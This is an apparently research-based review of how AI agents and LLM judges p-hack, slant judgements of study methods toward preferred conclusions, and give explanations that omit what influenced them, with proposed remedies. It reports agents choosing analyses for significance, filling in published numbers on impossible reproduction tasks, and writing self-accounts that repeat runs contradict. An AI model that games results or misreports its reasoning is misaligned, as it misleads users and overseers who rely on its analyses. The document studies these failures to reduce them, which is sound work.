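The main finding is also in doubt. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. Those teams' results contradicted the claim about ideology, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they were restored. The effect also became indistinguishable from zero when Auspurg and Brüderl used the outcome and weighting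 from the original experiment's report. The evidence that politics shaped these estimates is therefore weak, although there could be a real effect too small to detect with 71 teams.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Researchers can study agents more closely than human teams because an agent can repeat the same task many times with no memory of earlier attempts. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The trials recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after six and twelve months, and the programme affected none of them. They told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, and asked it to explore the data, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

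| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Typical number of tests run | Corrected p-value in the opening | No concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 10% | 35% |

The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant main finding, and the number of tests is the median of the counts the agents reported. Testing nine outcomes at two times takes 18 tests, which would give a 60% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Agents that run hundreds of tests will nearly always have something significant to report.

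The statistical methods were mostly fine. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effect. The programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The errors came from the agent's choice among analyses, so a reviewer who checked only the final analysis would probably find nothing wrong.

Simulated data might encourage unusual behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published studies. They reassigned the treatment at random in two of them and invented a treatment that nobody had received for the third. Luna still reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

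The three stronger agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, and Luna corrected 58% of its findings. However, the corrected figure rarely appeared in a report's opening paragraph, and the agents always returned the uncorrected p-value as their main result.

### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction based on how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. Suppose there is no true effect, and an analysis would be valid if someone had chosen it in advance. Its p-value then falls at or below any number *u* with probability *u*. But readers see the p-value only when the agent chooses that analysis, so they need the probability of such a low p-value given that choice. Bayes' rule gives:

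P(p ≤ u, given that the agent chose the analysis) = u × P(chosen, given p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The fraction at the end is the selection multiplier. It is 1 if the result doesn't affect the agent's choice, and 2 if the agent chooses the analysis twice as often when its p-value is that low as it does on average. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times the multiplier.

Researchers can estimate the multiplier by giving the agent the same request with different samples of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with a survey of 46 countries. The request came from an invented pro-immigration group that wanted a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6 Luna reported that people in countries with more immigrants supported government help for the unemployed less (p = 0.0123).

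They then drew many samples of 16 countries and ran Luna's chosen analysis on each. They sorted the samples by whether this gave a p-value of 0.0123 or less, and had Luna start afresh on 500 samples of each kind. Luna chose its original analysis in 79 of the 500 favourable samples (15.8%) and 32 of the 500 others (6.4%). If there were no effect, favourable samples would make up only 1.23% of all samples, so the overall rate is:

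0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% ≈ 6.5%

The multiplier is 15.8 / 6.5, or about 2.42, and the corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 2.42, or about 0.030. The finding remains significant, though the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. If the multiplier for the rent study's p-value of 0.03 were also 2.42, the corrected value would be about 0.07, which is not significant. But this multiplier can't be assumed to hold for another study, because it applies to one agent, request, dataset and p-value.

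Gunsilius and colleagues checked the method by giving Luna fixed rules for choosing among 108 analyses. Under one rule, it had to report an analysis named in advance, whatever the result. The multiplier was 1.00, and the p-value stayed at 0.026. Under another, it had to report the named analysis if the result was significant and in the client's favour, and otherwise report the most favourable alternative. This gave a multiplier of 14.31 and a corrected p-value of 0.37, close to the exact answer of 0.35.

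In the simulated employment trials, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But when the programme did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The correction also requires hundreds of repeat runs, and it assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that the user didn't revise the request after seeing results.

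A researcher could also keep adding repeat runs until the upper limit of the corrected p-value fell below 0.05. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this is another form of optional stopping, and that it can invalidate the correction unless the researcher uses limits designed for repeated checking.

### Agents that did not select on the result

Some agents showed no sign of favouring significant results. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues used data from a well-known study that surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked agents to report the most statistically compelling finding from the analyses the agents could justify. Three GPT models had multipliers between 1.72 and 1.98.

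Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It chose its original analysis in 90.2% of the favourable samples and 90.4% of the others. In nearly all its runs, it declined to lead with the most compelling result. On the full data, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

Sonnet may have behaved this way partly because it recognised the original study, which it named in 18.7% of its runs. But when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data, Sonnet named the study less often and the multiplier was still only 1.01. The same model reported false significant findings in 74% of the simulated employment trials, so its low multiplier on the restaurant data doesn't show how it will respond to a different request.

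Newer agents also seem less likely to adopt an assigned political view. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that assigned agents pro-immigration or anti-immigration personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant effects in the direction of their persona. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, none did.

Luna still chose a finding for its statistical significance when the request came from the pro-immigration group, and that finding was unwelcome to the user. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the request on the full data, Luna led with the same negative finding in 13 of 20 runs, and in 11 of 20 when the request came from an anti-immigration group. In this case, a low p-value influenced Luna's choice more than the user's politics did.

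### Requests that favour one answer

Stronger instructions can still change what agents conclude, at least with slightly older models. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with two Claude 4.5 models and two Qwen3 models. The agents tested one hypothesis in each of three datasets: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

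Each agent received one of five prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. Another encouraged the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the last openly encouraged specification search. An LLM judge then rejected runs with invented results or serious errors in method, leaving 3,303 runs.

Among these, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the last prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. These figures compare two strong, opposing instructions, so they are little guide to the effect of a mild hint.

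The choices behind the different conclusions varied by dataset. In the programming data, agents told to seek confirmation removed unusual observations much more often. In the football data, sceptical agents more often accounted for the same player appearing many times, which gives wider margins of error. In the television data, sceptical agents mostly used weights that account for how the survey chose its respondents, while confirmation-seeking agents tended to leave them out.

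The judge rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with 21% to 23% under the others. This screening removed many of the more aggressive choices, but the remaining analyses still reached very different conclusions, so checking each analysis separately isn't enough to remove the effect of the prompt.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in 640 sessions for a Stanford working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* The agents generally behaved consistently under ordinary requests, but their results became easier to influence when a request presented trying different specifications as a legitimate way to explore the data. This resembles the immigration experiment in which telling Claude Code to select supporting results changed its verdicts much more than its estimates.

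In the June 2026 reproducibility benchmark by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents received the data and code from 54 published papers and had to reproduce 221 results. For ten of these, some of the data or code was missing, so the right response was to report that the result could not be reproduced. In one condition the agents also received the published paper, and in another they received the paper and were asked to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones.

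| | Data and code only | With the paper | With the paper and the request to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, correct on the ten impossible tasks | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Codex, correct on the ten impossible tasks | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Codex, share of all tasks with no answer because of an error | 17.8% | 12.2% | 0.5% |

There is no sign that the request made Claude Code less accurate on the impossible tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues describe its accuracy as falling from 100% to 70% under the request, but it was already down to 63% when Claude Code saw the paper without the request. Codex did get worse, falling from 90% to 60%. Each percentage comes from only 30 attempts, three on each task. When the agents got these tasks wrong, they tended to fill in numbers from the published paper.

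### Did the result decide when to stop?

These experiments show much more about which analyses agents report than about when they stop. Every agent received a fixed dataset, so none could decide whether to collect more data. Bertran and colleagues mention optional stopping as a familiar way to inflate error rates, but their experiment measured conclusions and analytical choices.

An agent could still decide when to stop searching through the data it had. Suppose one agent tries analyses in turn and reports the first significant result, while another always runs 30 analyses and reports the most significant. Both select on results and would usually have a multiplier above 1, but only the first uses the results to decide when to stop. The multiplier measures the combined effect of everything that led to the agent's final choice, so it can't distinguish between these two ways of searching.

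When Luna analysed many samples of the restaurant data, an unusually large number of its reported p-values fell just below 0.05. This suggests that Luna may have stopped once a result crossed that threshold, because always picking the smallest p-value wouldn't particularly favour values just below 0.05. Luna could also have produced this pattern by keeping a default analysis and replacing it only when the result wasn't significant.

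The number of tests also varied widely. Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the state labels in the restaurant data to remove any effect of the minimum wage, then had GPT-6.1 Sol analyse the data 200 times. The model reported running between 12 and 1,252 tests per analysis, though half of the analyses used between 24 and 36. These counts alone don't show whether the model stopped sooner when it found a significant result.

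One run is some evidence against a double standard based on the user's wishes. In the analysis for the pro-immigration group, Luna tried six measures of support for welfare and found a negative estimate for each. It chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate" and stopped searching, even though the user would presumably have welcomed a positive one. Luna wrote in its log that checking the other measures was not a "result-driven decision to stop". But the repeat runs showed that results did affect which analysis it chose, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of what influenced it.

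The reproducibility benchmark comes closest to testing whether a desired answer keeps an agent working. Its agents always had a published result to match. Codex almost always produced an answer, which helped on possible tasks, but it also answered impossible tasks when it should have stopped. The researchers never reversed the published result to see whether agents would stop sooner for a different conclusion.

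### Reversing the interim data

A direct test would show an agent two versions of the same partial data, one with the result reversed, and ask whether to continue. None of these studies did this. The rent study could be adapted for such a test. Suppose the researchers have followed 100 of the planned 200 people, and the police have re-arrested 14 of the 50 who received help and 24 of the 50 who didn't. The p-value is about 0.04. The reversed version would swap the two re-arrest numbers, which leaves the p-value the same.

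The researcher asks the agent, in a fresh session for each version, whether to stop and report the result or recruit the other 100 people. If the study's plan specifies a single analysis after 200 people, the agent should continue in both versions. A second form of the test would leave the stopping rule out of the plan. There would then be no single right answer, but a fair agent should normally stop about equally often in both versions.

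Suppose the agent stops in 60 of 100 sessions when crime fell and 35 of 100 when it rose, a gap of 25 percentage points with a margin of error of about 13. Before calling this a double standard, the researcher would have to consider whether the direction of the result gives a good reason to stop. If a policy seems to be causing harm, there may be an ethical case for ending the study early. That would make an agent stop more often when crime rose, and could hide a bias toward stopping when it fell.

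Varying the user's stance helps with this problem. The researcher can show the agent identical data in which crime rose, once with a user who hopes the policy works and once with a user who hopes to show it doesn't. The possible harm is the same in both sessions, so it can't explain a difference in how often the agent stops. To study the agent's own prior, the researcher could choose an outcome where neither direction is harmful.

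The agent's reasons for continuing matter too. Rechecking the police records after a surprising result may be sensible, but switching to a different measure of crime because the first gave an unwelcome result is much harder to defend. The researcher should therefore record whether the agent asks for data on more people, checks the existing data or changes the analysis.

A longer version could let the agent request data in batches of 40 from simulated trials in which the policy has no effect. The researcher would then compare how often the agent falsely reported a fall in crime with how often it falsely reported a rise.

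## Why the judgement shifts inside the model

A model could learn a double standard from its training text, or from the rewards its developers later used to train it. It could also have the ability to judge methods properly but fail to use it. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, but nearly always in tasks other than rating a study's methods.

### Too few failures in the training text

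Models learn about science largely from published papers, which mostly report successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a study of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It also cites a sample of ordinary psychology papers in which 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Researchers may choose different questions for Registered Reports, which could explain part of the gap.

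A model trained on such papers might overestimate how often experiments succeed. It would then give null results too low a probability and too readily infer hidden flaws in the studies that report them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) similarly argues that a literature with few failed experiments "becomes a corpus that under-teaches falsification".

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes two experiments to test this. In the first, models would read the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each trial's chance of success, and researchers would compare the estimates with the real outcomes. The second would add records of related successes, failures or both to the prompt. The paper predicts that records of successes alone would make the forecasts worse.

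The evidence is indirect and mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites studies in which models played the participants in psychology experiments. The models often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes significant effects where the original study found none. Training on a mostly positive literature could cause this, but so could simulated participants who vary less than real ones. But Igoe and colleagues found that ordinary models generally gave biological hypotheses too low a probability, which doesn't suggest a general expectation of success.

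An excess of positive results also wouldn't necessarily teach a model to rate a null study's methods lower. If journals demand better methods before they publish a null result, null results would tend to appear alongside good methods in the training text. Models might learn the double standard more directly from reviewers who complain about small samples mainly when a result is null.

### Rewards for agreement

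Preference training is the usual explanation for why models favour the result a user hopes for. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and linked it to human preferences for replies that agree with the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then checked how strong that preference is. They used an LLM to grade how far each reply agreed with the user's claims in three datasets of human choices between replies. The choices came from paid workers in HH-RLHF, members of the public in Chatbot Arena, and people in five countries in Community Alignment.

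| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

When the two replies differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. One exception was invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 23.4 points, though it was slightly negative for such claims in Community Alignment.

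These figures weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. But a model rewarded mostly for agreeing with correct users could still learn to agree with users in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they don't know how much sycophancy such a small preference would produce.

They did train a small Llama model with an LLM judge in place of people. The judge scored replies for values such as supportiveness or social harmony, using criteria that another model had written. The criteria for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained towards such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked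 values that seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

Information about the user can also affect a model's judgement. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, and a profile of a different person made little difference. An assistant with a stored record of a city official's support for rent programmes might therefore slant its answer even if the request gives no hint of that support.

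### Impossible statistics in a group chat

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models use statistical knowledge when they weigh several sources. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a number, and asked six models for their own estimates. One source was an analyst whose message contained, depending on the version, a bare number, a sound method, a sound method with valid statistics, or the same method with statistics that the study couldn't have produced.

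In one chat, the analyst estimated from 2,400 accounts that a company kept 75% of its customers, with a 95% range from 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many accounts, the range should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. A range as narrow as the analyst's would take about 8 million accounts.

A chat about marketing included an impossible p-value of 0.00003, from an experiment that split 14 regions into two groups of seven. The test compares the real result with the results of every possible split. There are only 3,432 splits, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In a public health chat, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

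Pradhan and Goley first showed the models the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every valid message, so Pradhan and Goley counted a review as identifying an error only if it named the actual flaw. All six models identified the customer error at least 95% of the time. Five identified the public health error at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the marketing error more than 23% of the time.

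To measure how far the analyst influenced a model in the full chat, they used a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 if it matches the analyst's number. In one chat, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's narrow range was "suspicious", then estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

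When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sound method raised the index a good deal. Adding valid statistics raised it further, and adding impossible statistics instead raised it about 74% as much as the valid ones did. For example, if the index were 0.40 with the method alone and 0.60 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.55 with impossible ones. A careful reader would leave it at 0.40 or lower it.

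The 74% is an average over chats in which models could recognise the flaw and chats in which they mostly couldn't. Pradhan and Goley also report what share of the sources' total influence on the answer came from the analyst.

| Model and topic | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, customers | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, customers | 44% | 66% | 44% |
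| GPT-5.4, customers | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public health | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, public health | 76% | 84% | 88% |

In the customer chats, these three models gave the impossible statistics almost no credit, but they didn't penalise the analyst for them either. The public health chats are better evidence that models fail to use what they know. Both Claude models identified the flaw in the public health message at least 96% of the time when they saw the message alone, but in the chat the same flaw made the analyst more influential.

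The models' written reasoning suggests they usually didn't raise the problem. In the customer chats, the three Claude models questioned the impossible range in 15% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In the public health chats, they questioned the correlation in only 2% to 6% of cases.

### Which signal survives

Pradhan and Goley also used probes to study two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. A probe is a simple program that tries to predict which of two kinds of text a model has read from the numbers the model computes while reading. They trained each probe on one topic and tested it on another, to see whether the model represents the difference similarly across topics. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

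| What the probe had to tell apart | What the model read | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound methods and misapplied jargon | The full chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid and impossible statistics | The analyst's message alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Valid and impossible statistics | The full chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |

In the full chat, the models still carried a general signal of whether the analysis sounded appropriate, but not of whether its numbers were possible. Some information about the numbers may have remained, since a probe trained and tested only on customer chats scored 0.995 in OLMo, but the probe may have relied on superficial differences in how the numbers looked.

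An analyst who used technical language from the wrong kind of analysis influenced the models little more than one who made a bare claim.

Preference training doesn't seem to have caused the blind spot. OLMo's developers released versions from several stages of training, and the blind spot was already there before preference training began. At that stage, valid statistics raised the index only 0.02 more than impossible ones did, and by the end of training the difference was still only 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest that the cause is the training text. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with the study they describe, so training on them does little to teach a model to check them. They haven't tested this explanation.

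### Warnings lower trust in valid statistics too

Pradhan and Goley added warnings to the models' instructions. General advice to think critically had little effect. In a second warning, they told the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. In a third, they gave a checklist, with items such as whether the reported precision suited the sample size. A user would already need to know roughly what was wrong to write that checklist.

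The table shows the index for impossible statistics, followed by the index for valid ones, when the analyst disagreed with all the other sources.

| Model | No warning | Told to verify | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.28, 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.19, 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.48 |
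| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.54 |

All six models trusted valid statistics less when told to verify the statistics. The checklist lowered that trust in three models and raised it in the other three. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings make models more sceptical of all statistics instead of better at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

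That criticism of the checklist seems too harsh, since the checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics for every model. For Opus, the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22, but Opus also became much less willing to believe an analyst who had done nothing wrong.

### Knowing about a flaw and using it selectively

Pradhan and Goley didn't test whether models treat welcome and unwelcome conclusions differently, so applying their results to conclusion swaps is an inference. If a model can recognise a flaw without always looking for it or acting on it, the conclusion could affect when it looks or acts. For example, a model that can recognise a problem with how researchers measured rearrests might object to it when the study finds that crime rose, but ignore it when the study finds that crime fell.

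Other models have also disregarded their own findings, as Zahraei and colleagues' judges did when they detected unsupported claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an LLM judge that could inspect a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had reached their new location, but still failed the work because of a false note attributed to an expert.

Allen and Peterson suggest, on weak evidence, that more accurate models are easier to sway. Selective criticism would also fit this suggestion, because a model that can find more faults has more faults to choose from.

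A researcher could test for selective criticism by asking the model directly about the flaw, in a separate session for each version of the study. If the model identifies the flaw in both versions but lowers its rating for only one, an inability to spot the flaw can't explain the difference.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the bias?

A user may not be able to tell from a model's reasoning that it lowered a study's rating because the study found that crime rose. Experiments with other irrelevant cues suggest that models seldom mention such influences.

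Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six older models choose between pairs of texts with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. On factual questions, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Two other models' explanations mentioned them in 46% and 57% of cases. On creative writing, those figures fell to 0% and 5%, though the dates still shifted the two models' choices by about 30 points. The researchers asked for concise reasons, which left little room for a full account.

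Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges two summaries with false labels about which one a language model had written. They report that explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. One of their measures covers only cases in which the judge reached the same verdict without labels, so it can detect a slanted explanation even when the labels didn't change the verdict.

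Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) examined longer reasoning in *Context Over Content*. They asked three models to judge whether chatbot replies were safe, and sometimes added a sentence about what the scores would mean for the chatbot. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, called 33.1% of the subtly harmful replies in one test unsafe, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. Across the two safety tests, average shifts towards leniency were much smaller, between 2.2 and 3.5 points.

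DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of its answers for words that would show it had considered the stakes, and found none. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The lack of any matches is also suspicious, because the list included "consequence" and "production", which should turn up now and then in any discussion of dangerous chemicals. The search itself is worth checking for errors.

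In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested models' explanations by editing prompts and measuring what changed. In one test, models judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute after the user had given an opinion. For each model, the researchers picked 150 cases in which that opinion had reversed the model's answer, then asked the model to explain its answer. Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason about 1% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did.

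Claude Opus 4.8 did no better when it read the same conversations as an outsider. It attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time, including in 150 cases where the opinion matched the answer the model in the conversation would have given anyway. In a broader test, Opus had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and three tools that read the model's internal activity failed to improve its predictions.

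A model can give a plausible but wrong reason for its choice. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and the stated reason was that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

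## How procedure and training could reduce the shift

A model's explanation rarely shows what influenced its rating, so asking for one is a weak safeguard. Users have more control over what the model sees and when, and developers can also change the model through training.

### What a user can do without training

The most direct remedy is to collect the methods rating before the model is given the result. For the rent study, the user would paste in only the introduction and methods, ask about the sample size, comparison group and stopping rule, and save the answers before supplying the results. The result could then affect those answers only if the model predicted it. University ethics boards seem to have reacted to possible findings before the studies were run, and a model could likewise react to a finding implied by a title such as "How rent support prevents crime". Mahoney's reviewers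 who saw no results gave an average rating between those of the other two groups, as one would hope, though the groups were small. If the model lowers its rating once it has the results, the user can ask which part of the results points to a hidden flaw.

The equivalent for data analysis is to fix the analysis and the stopping rule before the model opens the file. When Gunsilius and colleagues made an agent report an analysis named in advance, the selection multiplier showed no effect of the results. But a written plan helps only if something enforces it. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select supporting results, it often declared support despite its own decision rule. It is safer to have an ordinary program run the planned analysis and print the result, and to label anything else the agent finds as exploratory.

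Users can also hide their stance. The city official can ask "How good are this study's methods?" without mentioning a hope of extending the programme. An assistant may have the same information in a stored profile, which can make it agree too readily, so it makes sense to switch the profile off as well.

Asking for an independent opinion helps less reliably. *SyPS* (2026) tested how a prompt's phrasing changes sycophancy. On one set of questions, asking for an independent evaluation lowered the sycophancy score by 0.20, while asking for reassurance raised it by 0.22. On a second set, in which users described personal disputes where they were in the wrong, asking for an independent evaluation lowered the score by only 0.04.

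Such requests may also make a model less likely to accept good information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models gave in to a user with how often they accepted new information in the prompt, including corrections of their mistakes. Across open models, with and without measures against sycophancy, the correlation between the two was 0.90. Leaving the stance out of the request avoids this problem.

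General warnings about bias have mixed effects, and the ones Pradhan and Goley tried lowered trust in valid statistics too. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three older models instructions against particular mental shortcuts. Telling the models to disregard the order of the options improved a measure of independence from order by 40.5%. But the instructions reduced accuracy by 4.4% on judgement problems, such as estimating a number after seeing a misleading one.

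The last remedy, which has worked on people, is to ask whether a criticism would stand if the result were reversed. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment and told some students to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way had it found the opposite. Those students no longer favoured the study that matched their views, while telling others to be fair and unbiased made little difference.

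A model asked whether its criticism would stand if the result were reversed might say yes even if it wouldn't. The user can test this by swapping the two re-arrest numbers, changing the words that give the direction, and showing the edited report to a fresh session. A criticism that keeps appearing for both versions doesn't depend on the result, though it may still be wrong. If a criticism appears for only one version, it needs a closer look, ideally after a few repeats, because a model's reviews vary even when the report stays the same.

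### Looking for evidence against a guess

Considering the opposite can also help a model choose what to test. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason ran in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, then let them propose other triples and said whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn very little. Proposing 1, 2, 3, which also fits the rule, would show that the guess is too narrow.

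Jhaveri and colleagues gave models 80 games of this kind, with various hidden rules and up to 45 rounds each. They counted a test as compatible if the proposed triple fitted the model's current guess and incompatible if it didn't. To check the fit, they had a language model turn each guess into a small program, then ran the program on the triple. Under ordinary instructions, the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across all eleven set-ups, so the models mostly proposed triples that fitted their guesses.

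One remedy, called think-in-opposites, was to have the model pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. After 8, 10, 12, for example, it might try a descending triple. When Qwen3 32B reasoned before answering, this raised its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.54, or from about one incompatible test in eight to one in three. Its success rate rose from 41% to 61%. A second remedy was to have the model look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its exact complement, so that a "no" also gave it information about a rule it was looking for.

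| Average share of hidden rules found | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups that answer at once | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the set-ups in which the model reasons first. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias. A compatible test can refute a guess if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. Switching on reasoning also made all three Qwen3 models more successful while lowering their ratios. The opposites prompt may have worked partly by making the tests more varied.

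The researchers then tried to train models to do this without the opposites prompt. They had a model play 1,600 games with the prompt, collected 72,000 of its test turns, and trained it to produce the same reasoning and tests under ordinary instructions. It then did about as well as it had with the prompt. On a new puzzle, finding the objects that switch on a machine, the trained models improved, though less than models given an opposites prompt for that puzzle. The smaller trained model, with 8 billion parameters, also solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems within six attempts, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

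This work is about which evidence a model looks for, so it is most relevant to agents that analyse data. Such an agent might learn to recheck police records after a welcome fall in crime as well as after an unwelcome rise, but that wouldn't necessarily make it rate other people's studies more evenly.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

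1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with no hint, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B.
3. Train the model to produce the saved reasoning and answer when it sees the question with the cue.

This training doesn't require knowing the right answer. Chua and colleagues picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. They then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when a cue pointed to it. Training cut this figure from 23 to 3 percentage points on new kinds of question, and from an average of 43 to 27 points for eight biases that were not part of the training. A control model trained on its own answers without any cues reached 16 and 38 points respectively, so some of the gain came from extra training alone.

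Training barely reduced the model's tendency to favour an answer because of its position, from 51% to 49%. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no cue text for the model to ignore. Swapping a study's conclusion poses a similar difficulty, because both versions report a result and neither is neutral. A version without results could serve as the neutral one, but a model may rate it lower just for being incomplete.

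*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, by Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), compares this method with a new one that works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The researchers record the activations for the plain question, then train the model to produce similar ones for the version with the cue by penalising the squared difference. They compare activations only over the text that both prompts share at the end. The table shows how often models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

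| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
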